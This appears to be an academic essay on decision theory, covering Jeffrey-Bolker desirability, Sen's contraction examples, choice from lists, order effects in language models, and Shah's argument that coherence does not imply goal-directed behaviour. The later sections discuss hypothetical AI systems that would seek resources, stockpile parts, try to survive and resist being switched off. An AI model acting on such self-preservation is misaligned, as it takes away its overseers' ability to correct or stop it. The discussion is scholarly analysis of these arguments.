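The Jeffrey-Bolker theory, in which preferences are about propositions, has no such requirement. Richard Jeffrey developed it, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem in 1966. If X and Y are in the domain, so are "not X", "X and Y" and "X or Y", except for contradictions. "The daughter gets the treat by a fair toss" is a proposition, and the mother can prefer it to "the daughter gets the treat without a toss". She doesn't need an opinion about an act that would make the first proposition certain.

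The average we used for the traveller's evening at home is one case of a general formula. For any propositions X and Y that can't both be true,

Des(X or Y) = [P(X) · Des(X) + P(Y) · Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

To apply it to gamble B, suppose that the agent thinks she is as likely as not to choose B. The proposition that she does can be true in three ways, and we extend the formula to all three:

| She chooses B and gets | Probability | Desirability | Product |
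|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.445 | 1 | 0.445 |
| nothing, with regret | 0.005 | −5 | −0.025 |

The products add up to 0.495 and the probabilities to 0.5, so choosing B has a desirability of 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99, as before. Dividing by 0.5 cancels out her uncertainty about what she will choose. If A has a desirability of 1, she prefers it.

Jeffrey's theory allows these preferences but does not explain them. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if the daughter's getting the treat is equally desirable with or without a fair toss, Jeffrey's theory rules out the mother's preference, just as the others do. They also want an explanation of why the toss makes the outcome better, and labeling the outcome "fair" does not provide one.

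Their solution is to describe a possibility by both what is actually the case and what would be the case under each relevant supposition, such as that the coin lands tails. A fair toss is then the proposition that the daughter would get the treat on heads and the son would get it on tails. If the coin lands heads, the daughter has the treat, as she would if her mother had given it to her, but the son would have had it on tails, and the mother cares about this. Regret has the same structure, since getting nothing from B is worse for someone who could have had 100 million. Fairness and regret therefore need no special labels, because both are relations between what happened and what could have happened.

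Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two easily confused assumptions. Ethical actualism holds that only what actually happens matters. Separability, the condition behind the sure-thing principle, holds that the value of what would happen in one state does not depend on what would happen in another. The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability in 1952 by arguing that if a coin lands heads, it can't also land tails, so what it would have yielded on tails shouldn't affect the comparison. Broome cited this argument with approval, asking how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument supports at most ethical actualism, which does not entail separability. They prove that, given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, an agent maximises expected utility in the standard sense if and only if she satisfies both assumptions. They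 think rationality requires neither.

The mother's preference supports them. She has a good answer to Broome's question, which is that the toss was fair to her son because it could have gone the other way. One could reply that the fairness of the toss is an actual fact about it. But that fact consists in what would have happened on tails, so including it in the outcome concedes their point.

#### Weaker uniqueness

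Savage's theorem fixes the agent's probabilities once we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Bolker's theorem usually doesn't fix them even then. If we set the desirability of a tautology to 0, then any pair P and Des that represents the agent's preferences can be replaced by

P′(X) = P(X) · [c · Des(X) + 1] and Des′(X) = a · Des(X) / [c · Des(X) + 1],

where a is positive and c is any number that keeps c · Des(X) + 1 positive for every X.

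Suppose an agent thinks that a good event and a bad event are equally likely, that one of them must happen, and that their desirabilities are 1 and −1. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, we get a second description of her:

| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good event | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Bad event | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.25 |

In the new description she is more optimistic, but the good event matters less to her and the bad event matters more. For each event, the product of probability and desirability is the same as before, and so are her preferences. The theory therefore gives no way to tell whether she thinks the two events are equally likely.

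The ambiguity disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then only c = 0 keeps c · Des(X) + 1 positive everywhere. Savage's axioms, by contrast, require utility to have both limits. Mongin and Baccelli find this solution artificial because it places a condition on the desirability function and not directly on the agent's preferences.

They have other objections to Bradley's use of Jeffrey's theory as a general foundation for decision theory. They think merging states, acts and outcomes does not solve the problem of how the three are related. Bolker's theorem also places strong conditions on the domain. Every proposition except the contradiction must have a positive probability and be divisible without end into more specific ones. Savage allows events of probability zero, which matter in game theory and whenever an agent plans over several stages.

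Bolker's impartiality axiom also has little support apart from its role in the proof. To test whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable, we combine each with the same third proposition, which is more or less desirable than they are, and check whether the results are equally desirable. If the two are equally probable, the third shifts their desirability by the same amount. The axiom says that a pair that passes this test with one such third proposition passes it with any other. Bolker and Jeffrey both admitted that they had no independent argument for this, and Mongin and Baccelli add that Savage's P4 may be no better justified.

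Theories like Bell's contain expected utility as a special case, and some would rather use them to study its limits. These theories keep outcomes as sums of money and change the rule for evaluating them. They explain Allais's choices, but not the place of regret or fairness among the things an agent wants, which Bradley and Stefánsson set out to explain.

Joyce repaired the weak uniqueness by giving the agent a second basic attitude, a ranking of propositions by how likely she thinks they are. A condition linking this ranking to her preferences makes her probabilities unique. Mongin and Baccelli object that this abandons the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. This is a drawback for a theorist who wants to infer beliefs from choices, but Savage's theory can't do that on its own either, as Mr Smith's bets showed.

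## The second-largest slice and preferences about position

A dinner guest can care about the slices of cake she leaves on the plate, just as the traveller cared about the holiday he had turned down. Suppose she likes cake but doesn't want to look greedy, so she always takes the second-largest slice. From slices of 80, 100 and 120 grams, she takes the 100-gram slice. If the plate holds only the 80-gram and 100-gram slices, she takes the 80-gram one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen used a similar example, without the weights, to argue that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking beyond the choices to her aims, values or norms.

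Her choices break the contraction property, also called property alpha. It requires that an option chosen from a set is still chosen from any smaller set that contains it. If C(S) stands for what she chooses from a menu S, then

if T ⊆ S, x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ T, then x ∈ C(T).

Someone who picks an apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should still pick the apple when the orange is gone. The guest picks the 100-gram slice from three slices, but switches to the 80-gram slice when the largest, which she hadn't picked, is gone. No utility function over slices fits both choices, because the first requires u(100) > u(80) and the second requires u(80) > u(100).

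Baccelli and Mongin consider this failure more basic than the traveller's. He at least had preferences between pairs of options, whereas the guest can't be acting on the same preference between the 80-gram and 100-gram slices in both cases. She also breaks the property again with every larger slice her host adds, even though her behaviour is very regular.

### Menus that carry information

Sen's other well-known guest accepts an invitation to tea from someone she barely knows, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the options reverses her choice between tea and staying at home, so she too seems to break the contraction property.

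In her case, the extra option changes what she believes. Suppose that tea in respectable company has a utility of 10, staying at home has 6, and tea in a house where people take cocaine has 0. If she is 90 per cent sure that her acquaintance is respectable, accepting has an expected utility of 9. The offer of cocaine reduces that probability to zero without changing her utilities, so accepting now has an expected utility of 0 and she stays at home. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had noticed it in 1957, with the example of a diner who judges an unfamiliar restaurant by the other dishes it serves.

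Walter Bossert (2001) dealt with the example without using probabilities, by replacing each option with the set of outcomes it might lead to. At first, "tea" means either tea in a respectable house or tea in a house with cocaine. After the offer it can only mean the second. The guest can then have a single consistent ranking that puts the uncertain tea above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house with cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin praise the model for connecting the example to the theory of choice under uncertainty, but point out that the contraction property holds only vacuously, because the uncertain tea isn't on the second menu and the property therefore doesn't apply to the guest's two choices.

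Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, doubts that the guest offered cocaine breaks the contraction property. Suppose she hears about the cocaine first, and then learns that there is none left. She would presumably still stay at home, since she would still be visiting a cocaine user. So her choices depend on the order in which she sees the menus. The contraction property is about the settled choices of someone who has already learned all she can from the menus, and once this guest has, she stays at home in both cases. The guest with the cake, by contrast, can know everything about both plates and still choose as she did.

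Baccelli also discusses an ascetic from Sen's paper, who fasts when there is plenty of food but eats when there is very little. The ascetic wants his fast to be his own decision, which it would not be if he had to go hungry anyway. On Baccelli's reading, he cares which menu he faces and would choose one with plenty of food over one with little. These choices between menus satisfy the contraction property, even though his choices of what to eat do not.

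### Manners as a list of prohibitions

The obvious missing information in the guest's case is the rule she follows. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent such a rule as a list of prohibitions, each pairing a menu with an option that one may not take from it. One of their examples, also from Sen, is a person who won't take the last apple from a basket but will take an apple if there are two. The list for this person has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the only alternative is to take nothing.

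An agent is rational relative to such a norm if some preference relation explains her choices among the permitted options. On every menu, she must choose exactly those permitted options that are at least as good as all the other permitted ones. If the norm forbids the largest slice, the guest passes easily:

| Slices on the plate (grams) | Permitted | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 80, 100, 120 | 80, 100 | 100 |
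| 80, 100, 120, 140 | 80, 100, 120 | 120 |

She simply prefers more cake to less, within the limits of good manners.

Baccelli and Mongin adapt the contraction property to this model. Suppose that everything permitted on one menu is also permitted on another, and that she chooses from the second menu an option that is permitted on the first. The adapted property requires her to choose it from the first menu too. But the 100-gram slice is forbidden on the two-slice plate, so the property does not apply to Sen's pair of choices. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the model saves the property only trivially.

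This is true of Sen's pair, but the adapted property does rule out some choices. For example, it rules out the guest taking the 80-gram slice from the plate of four and the 100-gram slice from the plate of three, because both slices are permitted on both plates. No preference, whether for larger slices or anything else, could explain those choices.

This result depends on knowing the norm. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu. So for any agent, we could write a list that forbids everything she didn't choose, and her choices would count as rational. They don't claim that every such list is a sensible norm, since they only want a way to include norms in the theory of choice. But a theorist who uses their approach needs evidence for the norm other than the choices it is supposed to explain, much as Sen argued.

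#### A price on politeness

A prohibition allows no exceptions, whereas most people's manners have a price. Suppose a guest values a slice at its weight in grams, minus 50 if it is the largest on the plate. She makes both of Sen's choices:

| Plate | Value of each slice | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 100 | 80, 50 | 80 |
| 80, 100, 120 | 80, 100, 70 | 100 |
| 80, 140 | 80, 90 | 140 |

In the last row, the slices differ so much in size that she takes the larger one. Under the prohibition, she would take the smaller one however small it was. So we can tell from her choices which kind of manners she has, provided we can vary the slices and know that she is following a rule about size.

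### Slices described by rank

Baccelli has a simpler way to make sense of the guest with the strict rule, which is to describe the slices as she does. Let t₁ be the largest slice on the plate, t₂ the second largest, and so on. Then

C({t₁, t₂}) = C({t₁, t₂, t₃}) = {t₂}.

She takes the second-largest slice from every plate. The two-slice menu is now part of the three-slice menu, so the contraction property applies to her choices, and they satisfy it.

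In their later paper, Baccelli and Mongin list description by rank among the descriptions that make the property hold vacuously. Baccelli's earlier verdict seems right, because "largest" and "second-largest" are options on both plates. A guest who took the second-largest of three slices and the largest of two would therefore violate the property under this description.

The description works only for someone who cares about nothing but rank. The guest who will give up only so much to be polite takes the second-largest slice when the choice is between 80 and 100 grams, but the largest when it is between 80 and 140. We need both weight and rank to explain her choices. "100 grams, the largest" and "100 grams, the second-largest" are then different outcomes, and the property no longer applies to Sen's pair.

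Even the plate and the rule together may not determine the guest's choice. If everyone else at the table has already eaten, she can take the larger of the last two slices without being rude. She would then choose differently from the same plate on different evenings, so C would not even be a function of the menu. Baccelli mentions this possibility and notes that Sen could have used it to strengthen his case, since choices that don't seem to form a choice function can still be coherent.

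Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's paper. One is that no formal condition on choices is valid without exception. The other is that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without assuming something about the agent's preferences. Sen's examples support the second claim better than the first. Suppose the guest has a twin who makes the same choices but cares only about cake, not manners. The twin's choices are inconsistent and the guest's are not, even though the two differ only in their preferences. But the guest satisfies the contraction property once we describe the options as she sees them. Baccelli suggests that coherent choices may always satisfy it, although we can't know in advance what the options have to be.

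### An agent who always takes the item on the left

The guest has an understandable reason to care about rank, but it is harder to see why anyone would care about left and right. Suppose an agent choosing between two items on a table always takes the one on the left. Offered a pen and a mug, she takes the pen if it is on the left and the mug if they are swapped.

A utility function defined only over items would need u(pen) > u(mug) for the first choice and u(mug) > u(pen) for the second. Giving every item the same utility would avoid the contradiction, but then the function would be compatible with anything she did and would not explain why she always goes left.

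Her choices make sense if utility depends on the item and its place:

U(item, left) = v(item) + b

U(item, right) = v(item)

Here v is the value of the item itself and b is a bonus for being on the left. She takes the left-hand item whenever v(left item) + b > v(right item), so she always does so if b is greater than the difference in value between any two items. Suppose the pen has a value of 3, the mug 5 and a scarf 8. The largest difference is 5, so a bonus of 6 is enough to make her take the left-hand item every time. With a bonus of 4, she makes one exception:

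| Left | Right | Utility of left item | Utility of right item | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen | mug | 7 | 5 | pen |
| mug | scarf | 9 | 8 | mug |
| pen | scarf | 7 | 8 | scarf |

The exception shows that the scarf is worth more to her than the pen, by a margin larger than the bonus. If she never makes an exception, we can't learn anything about v from her choices, and the scarf could be her favourite item or her least favourite.

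### Choice from lists and choice with frames

*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) develops a theory of agents whose choices depend on order. These agents choose from a sequence of items instead of a set. The sequence may be an arrangement on a shelf, a series of job offers, or the order in which research topics occur to someone. The paper's examples include a preference over pairs of items and places, like the one above.

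Their main condition is partition independence. If we divide a list in two and the agent chooses from each part, then between the two winners in their original order, she must end up with the item she would choose from the whole list. They prove that this is equivalent to a version of the contraction property for lists, which requires that removing an item she didn't choose never changes her choice.

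An agent who moderately prefers items on the left breaks this condition. Suppose that the first item in a row gets a bonus of 4, and that the row is pen, mug, scarf. With the bonus included, the utilities are 7, 5 and 8, so she takes the scarf. If we remove the pen, which she didn't choose, the mug comes first and its utility rises to 9, so she takes the mug. If she instead chooses in stages, the mug beats the scarf and then the pen beats the mug, which leaves her with the item she values least before the bonus.

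Rubinstein and Salant show that an agent satisfies partition independence if and only if she ranks the items, with ties allowed, chooses one of the highest-ranked items on the list, and uses position only to break ties. Within each group of tied items, she must always take the first or always take the last. An employer satisfies it if she grades all applicants and, when several share the top grade, hires the one she interviewed first. So does a shopper who takes the first item that is good enough, since she treats all satisfactory items as tied.

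The agent who always takes the leftmost item satisfies the condition. The theorem represents her as ranking all items equally and breaking every tie in favour of the first. Her choices could mean either that she has a liking for the left that outweighs everything else or that she doesn't care which item she gets. We could find out which by taping a coin to the right-hand item. If she likes money but is indifferent between the items, she will now take the one on the right, whereas if her liking for the left is strong enough, she will leave the coin behind.

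In a second paper, *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), Salant and Rubinstein treat position as one example of a frame, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. A choice problem consists of a set of options A and a frame f. The theorist can collect every option the agent chooses from A under at least one frame, and ask whether these are the best options according to some underlying preference.

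For the agent with a bonus of 4, the two frames are the two ways of arranging a pair of items. She takes the scarf over the pen in both arrangements, so we can infer that she prefers the scarf. With the pen and the mug, or the mug and the scarf, she takes whichever is on the left, so we can't infer a preference. With this method, we never attribute to her a preference that position could have produced, but we miss her real preference for the mug over the pen.

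The agent's choices fit both a model in which position is part of what she wants and one in which it interferes with her getting what she wants. A theorist who calls position a frame has already decided that it is irrelevant, and principles of individuation were meant to guide that kind of decision.

### Telling a preference from a bias

An agent who likes the left and an agent who reaches left only out of habit can be willing to pay the same amount to have an item moved. Suppose the pen, worth 3, is on the left and the mug, worth 5, is on the right. If taking an item from the left is worth an extra 4 to her, she takes the pen and gets a utility of 7. If the mug were on the left, she would take that and get 9, so swapping them is worth 2 to her. If she instead gets nothing from the left but knows she reaches for it out of habit, she expects to get the pen, with a utility of 3, unless someone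 moves the mug to the left, in which case she gets 5. The swap is again worth 2 to her.

To separate the preference from the habit, we have to hold fixed which item she gets. We could tell her that she will receive the mug either way, and ask how much she would pay to have it on the left when she picks it up. The agent with the preference would pay up to 4, and the agent with the habit would pay nothing. Unlike some of the comparisons that the Allais gambles required, we can offer this one as a real choice. If "yes" and "no" are side by side on a screen, the habit may determine her answer, so the experimenter should put "yes" on the left half the time.

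A second test is to show her the pattern in her choices and ask whether she accepts it. This resembles Dreier's proposal to ask the traveller whether he cared about what he turned down. The two tests together separate several explanations:

| Why she takes the left-hand item | Would she pay to have her own item on the left? | Her likely response to the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| She likes things on the left | yes | "That's what I wanted" |
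| She thinks better items are on the left | no | she accepts it if she still trusts the arrangement |
| She doesn't care which item she gets | no | she doesn't mind |
| Habit | no | she would like to choose again |

The second row covers search engines, which Rubinstein and Salant mention. A high position may indicate that a result is popular or relevant, so even someone who cares only about quality can sensibly choose it. Position is then evidence about the options, like the offer of cocaine. That person wouldn't pay to move a result to the top, because moving it wouldn't make it better.

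#### The stocking experiment

People may not know the pattern until someone shows it to them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

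These people did not endorse a preference for the right, so it would be odd to put one into their utility functions. But their denials are weaker evidence than they look, because each person chose only once, and about a quarter would have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had no effect. Although the pattern exists in the group, some of those who denied being influenced may have been correct. To apply the test to an individual, we would have to let her choose many times and then show her the record.

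The effect may depend on the order in which people examined the stockings rather than on right and left. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may have followed a shopper's habit of looking around before deciding, which favours the items they see last. If so, examining the stockings from right to left should have made them favour the leftmost pair.

#### Order effects elsewhere

Other studies have found advantages for different positions. Rubinstein and Salant cite research on figure skating, synchronised swimming, the Eurovision Song Contest and a contest for violinists and pianists, where judges tended to give more points as the event went on, which gave the last few performers an advantage. People choosing a product from a grocery shelf tend to take one from the middle. In an experiment by Wendy Liu and Itamar Simonson, people saw ten products in turn and decided at each step whether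 to keep their current favourite or replace it with the new one. Among those who bought something, about 14 per cent bought the first product and 18 per cent the second, compared with the 10 per cent expected if order made no difference.

In their own survey, Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal, with seven acceptable papers but time to read only three. The papers had arbitrary numbers from 1 to 7.

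| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who would read it | 79% | 61% | 54% | 39% | 14% | 20% | 34% |

About 39 per cent chose papers 1, 2 and 3, and another 19 per cent chose the first, the middle and the last. These students had to pick three papers knowing only their numbers, so they probably had no fondness for the number 1 itself. But their way of picking could affect which paper gets published. Suppose an editor reads the first, middle and last papers. If the fifth of seven is the best, she will probably never read it. If two more papers arrive, the fifth is in the middle of the list, and she may well read and publish it. Adding options would then make an existing option more likely to be chosen, even though she judges the papers she reads by a fixed standard.

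The variety of these effects counts against treating them as preferences for a position. They favor the end of a song contest, the middle of a shelf and the beginning of a list of papers, so a utility function would need a different position bonus for each task. Fatigue, a judge's rising marks and the need to pick something explain the effects without such preferences, and also predict when the effects should disappear.

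#### What the polite guest would say

The guest with the cake would readily accept the pattern in her choices. She can explain the rule she follows, and she would apply it to a plate she has never seen. On the payment test, however, if her host put the largest slice on her plate, she would probably be delighted and wouldn't pay to exchange it for the second largest. In 1997 Sen gave a similar example of a guest at a garden party who would be glad if the host assigned her the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it herself. The guest with the cake dislikes taking the largest slice, not having it. The description of the outcome should therefore include her act of choosing, and rank matters only because it determines whether that act is greedy.

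A preference for choosing from the left is strange but formally rational, like a love of getting soaked on a walk. But if someone wants the best item and picks the left one out of habit, whoever arranges the table decides what she gets. Suppose a stallholder charges her a cent to exchange her mug for a pen, then a cent to exchange it back, and always puts the item he is offering on the left. After a hundred exchanges, she has her original mug and has lost a dollar. She would want the dollar back, whereas someone who enjoys choosing from the left may think it well spent.

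### Order effects in language models

Researchers who fit utility functions to language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have to deal with order effects, because a model's answer can change when the options are swapped. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If a model picks the first option both times, each outcome gets a score of one half, which the fitted utilities represent as indifference. Rubinstein and Salant's theorem likewise treats the agent who always takes the leftmost item as indifferent. Indifference may often be the correct reading, but averaging can also hide a small difference in value. An agent with a bonus of 4 would seem indifferent between the pen and the mug, though she values the mug more.

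A language model's apparent preference for a position may be partly a preference for a label. Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and attributed most of the effect to the letters that label the options. The models were more likely to produce some letters, such as A, whatever the answer beside them. Swapping two answers while the labels stay in place changes both the letter and the position of each answer, so an experimenter has to vary the two separately to tell their effects apart.

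## A twitching robot and preferences over world histories

The stallholder who charged a cent for every swap of the mug and the pen was running a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave her worse off than if she had refused them all. Many theorists use money pumps to argue that an agent should satisfy the axioms, because an agent who violates them can lose what she values and get nothing in return.

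The simplest money pump exploits circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and who would rather have any fruit than none. Suppose she has an apple and a trader charges a cent per swap:

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
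|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | quince | 1 cent |
| 2 | quince | pear | 2 cents |
| 3 | pear | apple | 3 cents |

She prefers what she gets each time, but ends up with her original apple and three cents less. The trader can then start again. Since she could have spent the money on more fruit, she has lost something she wants.

### A traveller who pays twice

The trader's victim may have wanted the whole sequence of trades. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to go to Paris for a while and then come home.

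Her utility function covers world histories. A world history is the whole course of events from beginning to end, including the agent's own actions. Suppose each flight costs her 100 units of utility and that she values the possible histories as follows:

| History | Value before fares | Fares | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She goes to Paris and never returns | −400 | 100 | −500 |
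| She spends a week in Paris and returns | 500 | 200 | 300 |

She does best by paying for both flights. The fruit buyer could similarly claim that she enjoys having an apple, then a quince, then a pear, then an apple again, and that the experience is worth three cents. As with other redescriptions, anybody can offer this defence, whether or not it is true.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used histories to show that an agent with any behaviour at all maximises the expected value of some utility function. He starts from the agent's policy, a rule that gives its action after every possible history so far. If h is the history so far and a is an action, let

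U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers over all the steps.

A hypothetical robot can twitch or stay still at each of two steps. Its policy is to twitch both times, whatever has happened.

| First action | Second action | Utility of first action | Utility of second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twitch | twitch | 1 | 1 | 2 |
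| twitch | still | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| still | twitch | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| still | still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gets the highest possible total by twitching twice. The same method works for a more complicated policy in an uncertain world. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone pokes the robot after the first step, and its policy is to twitch, then stay still if poked and twitch again if not. Its expected utility is 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 2, and it would be 2 whatever the chance of a poke. No policy can get more than 1 per step, and any policy that acts differently after a history the robot might reach gets less than 2.

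The construction needs a small correction if the agent's actions can affect the number of steps. Imagine a robot that could run for four steps, with the policy of switching itself off immediately and, if it is still running after that, twitching at every remaining step. It gets 1 for switching itself off. But if it stays on at the first step and follows its policy afterwards, it gets 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so its policy no longer maximises its utility. Giving it 0 at every step after its first departure from the policy fixes this. Shah accepted the correction and explained that he had assumed the run never ends early.

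Other utility functions fit the twitching robot's behavior. Grace points out that the robot might want the exact history that is unfolding, twitches included, or it might be indifferent between all outcomes. Indifference fits because every policy is optimal when all histories have the same utility.

### Maximising some function and having a goal

Shah's construction shows that an agent maximises some utility function whatever policy it follows. To exclude any policies, we have to say which function it maximises, and that usually excludes most of them. The construction provides a function only after we know the policy, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will do. One critic nicknamed the result the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

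It also doesn't follow that the robot wants to twitch. Suppose a different robot wants to twitch as many times as possible in ten steps. If it twitches at the first step, its battery has an even chance of dying right afterwards. If it plugs itself in at the first step, it can twitch at the other nine.

| First action | Expected number of twitches |
|---|---|
| Twitch | 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 |
| Plug itself in | 9 |

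This robot plugs itself in, and it would also have a reason to stockpile spare parts and to stop anyone from switching it off. Shah's robot twitches and lets its battery die, and it loses no utility by doing so under his utility function.

The difference matters for arguments about AI. Some writers had argued that a highly intelligent system would not let others exploit it, so it would maximise expected utility. They argued that such a system would be dangerous because it would seek resources and resist being switched off. Shah replied that these dangers come from goal-directed behaviour, by which he meant, roughly, behaviour that looks as if it aims at some result. The money-pump argument doesn't show that a system will behave like this, because the twitching robot maximises expected utility too. Shah concluded that anyone who thinks a system will have goals needs a further reason, such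 as that people will want to build systems that have them. He did not conclude that AI is safe.

### Choices from many menus

Shah's result may seem to depend on watching the robot follow a single path through history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to choices between many lotteries, so the robot might violate them if we offered it more choices.

Suppose an experimenter can move the robot's limbs for it. She offers it pairs of buttons, and each button selects a two-step sequence for her to carry out. TT stands for two twitches, TS for a twitch followed by stillness, and SS for no movement at all. The robot chooses TT over TS, TS over SS, and SS over TT. If the outcomes are these sequences, no utility function fits the robot's choices, because they form a cycle, as the fruit buyer's did.

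Lotteries can produce a similar failure. Suppose the robot chooses TT over TS, but chooses an even chance of TS or SS over an even chance of TT or SS. The first choice requires u(TT) > u(TS). The second requires

½u(TS) + ½u(SS) > ½u(TT) + ½u(SS),

which means that u(TS) > u(TT).

But a full history also includes the buttons on offer and the button the robot pressed. If U assigns 1 to pressing the button that the robot does press from each pair, all its choices are optimal again. So the construction works however much we learn about what the robot would do in other situations, provided that the history records both the situation and the action. If we leave out either, different pairs can offer the same outcome, and the robot's choices can conflict.

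Shah has conceded that maximising expected utility is a real constraint once we know how a system would behave in other circumstances. This is true only if something limits what counts as an outcome. For example, someone who studies a bacterium swimming towards food will naturally treat energy as a scarce resource and ignore the possibility that the bacterium prefers a particular route. She can then find that it wastes energy. Her conclusion depends on her knowledge of bacteria as well as on the axioms.

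Shah's function also has implications for choices that the robot never faces. In the original example, it assigns utilities of 1 to TS, 2 to TT and 0 to SS, so it makes TS exactly as good as an even chance of TT or SS. If we offer the robot this choice and it strictly prefers one option, we can't keep the old function. We can always write a new one that includes the offer in the history, but this means that the old function never described the robot's attitude to lotteries.

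### Limits on the utility function

#### Final states only

One way to give the theory content is to let utility depend only on the final state of the world. The fruit buyer then can't justify her trades. She ends up with an apple and three cents less, when she could have had an apple and kept her money by refusing every trade.

Even this conclusion assumes that she wants the money. All her trades would be optimal under a function that gives every final state the same utility, or one that gives higher utility to having less money. The restriction therefore excludes a policy only if we know something about which final states the agent prefers. If twitching leaves no trace, TT and SS lead to the same final state, so the robot can't strictly prefer twitching to staying still, though it may be indifferent and twitch anyway.

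In practice, most actions leave traces. The traveller comes home with memories and a stamp in her passport, and twitching wears out a robot's joints. If a final state includes every such detail, it may record almost the whole history, and utility over states becomes nearly as permissive as utility over histories. Shah doubts that restricting utility to states helps unless we describe the states coarsely, using only the features that humans care about. One of his critics proposed considering an environment that keeps no record of the agent's actions. Shah replied that this again assumes the agent cares about states, which was the claim that needed support.

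A coarse description of final states also excludes preferences that seem reasonable. Very few people care only about how things stand at the end of their lives. If the description leaves out the traveller's memories, her best option is to stay at home, because the trip costs her money and returns her to the same place.

A less severe restriction is to give each state a fixed utility and add up the utilities of the states along the way. This counts the traveller's days in Paris, but still can't explain why she pays for both flights. If a day in Paris is worth more to her than a day at home, she should not pay to come back, and if it is worth less, she should not have paid to go. To represent her, we have to make how long she has been away, or how tired of Paris she is, part of the state. That explains her flights, but we could equally explain the fruit buyer's purchases by including how long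 she has had the same fruit, so this restriction also depends on what we allow into a state.

#### Simple functions only

Another option is to require that the utility function have a short description. Shah himself expects that an agent with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because people can write down only fairly simple functions.

Most patterns of behaviour cannot be uniquely best under any utility function with a short description. A robot that can twitch or stay still at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. There are only about two million strings of zeros and ones with 20 digits or fewer, so utility functions with descriptions that short can make at most about two million of these patterns uniquely best.

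The limit doesn't exclude the original robot. "1 for a twitch, 0 for anything else" is about as short as a utility function can be, and it doesn't give the robot a goal in the ordinary sense, so long as the robot loses no utility for steps at which it is broken. The limit does exclude a robot that connects a random number generator to its motors, an example that Shah later adopted. The generator is easy to build, but any utility function that singles out the resulting pattern must usually be about as long as the pattern itself.

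### The best way to predict a system

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses the connection between utility and goals. For Fernandez, the important question is whether it is a good idea to model a system as maximising expected utility. If that model is your best way of predicting what the system will do, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you.

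He distinguishes two ways a model can be best. It may save time, as when you predict a chess program's next move by asking what you would do to win, instead of working through its code by hand. Or it may allow a shorter description. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that maximises Shah's utility function. The second program would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot doesn't count as goal-directed. The choice of programming language changes a program's length by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length.

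This improves on the simple limit on length because it compares the utility function and everything needed to apply it with a purely mechanical description. The robot's utility function is short, but including it doesn't make the program shorter.

Fernandez thinks most systems more intelligent than us will be best modelled as maximising expected utility, or something close to it. He also expects most such systems to seek computing power and try to survive, because he would do the same in their place if he had their goals.

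Shah replied that the definition proves too much. Many people without technical knowledge can best predict a laptop by treating it as if it had goals, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against the first version of the definition, which depends on what the observer knows, but is weaker against the second, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop is the same whether or not its owner understands computers. A defender of the definition pointed out that it should count mice as having goals too, yet nobody concludes that mice are dangerous. On this view, the danger depends on how powerful the goal-directed system is.

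Another commenter doubted that the definition would help anyone assess a proposed design. To find out whether a system is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with how various maximisers behave. But if we knew how it behaves, we could check directly whether it would deceive us. Shah thought the two positions were compatible, because he wanted people to base their arguments about AI on goals, which Fernandez does.

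### Pressure towards coherence

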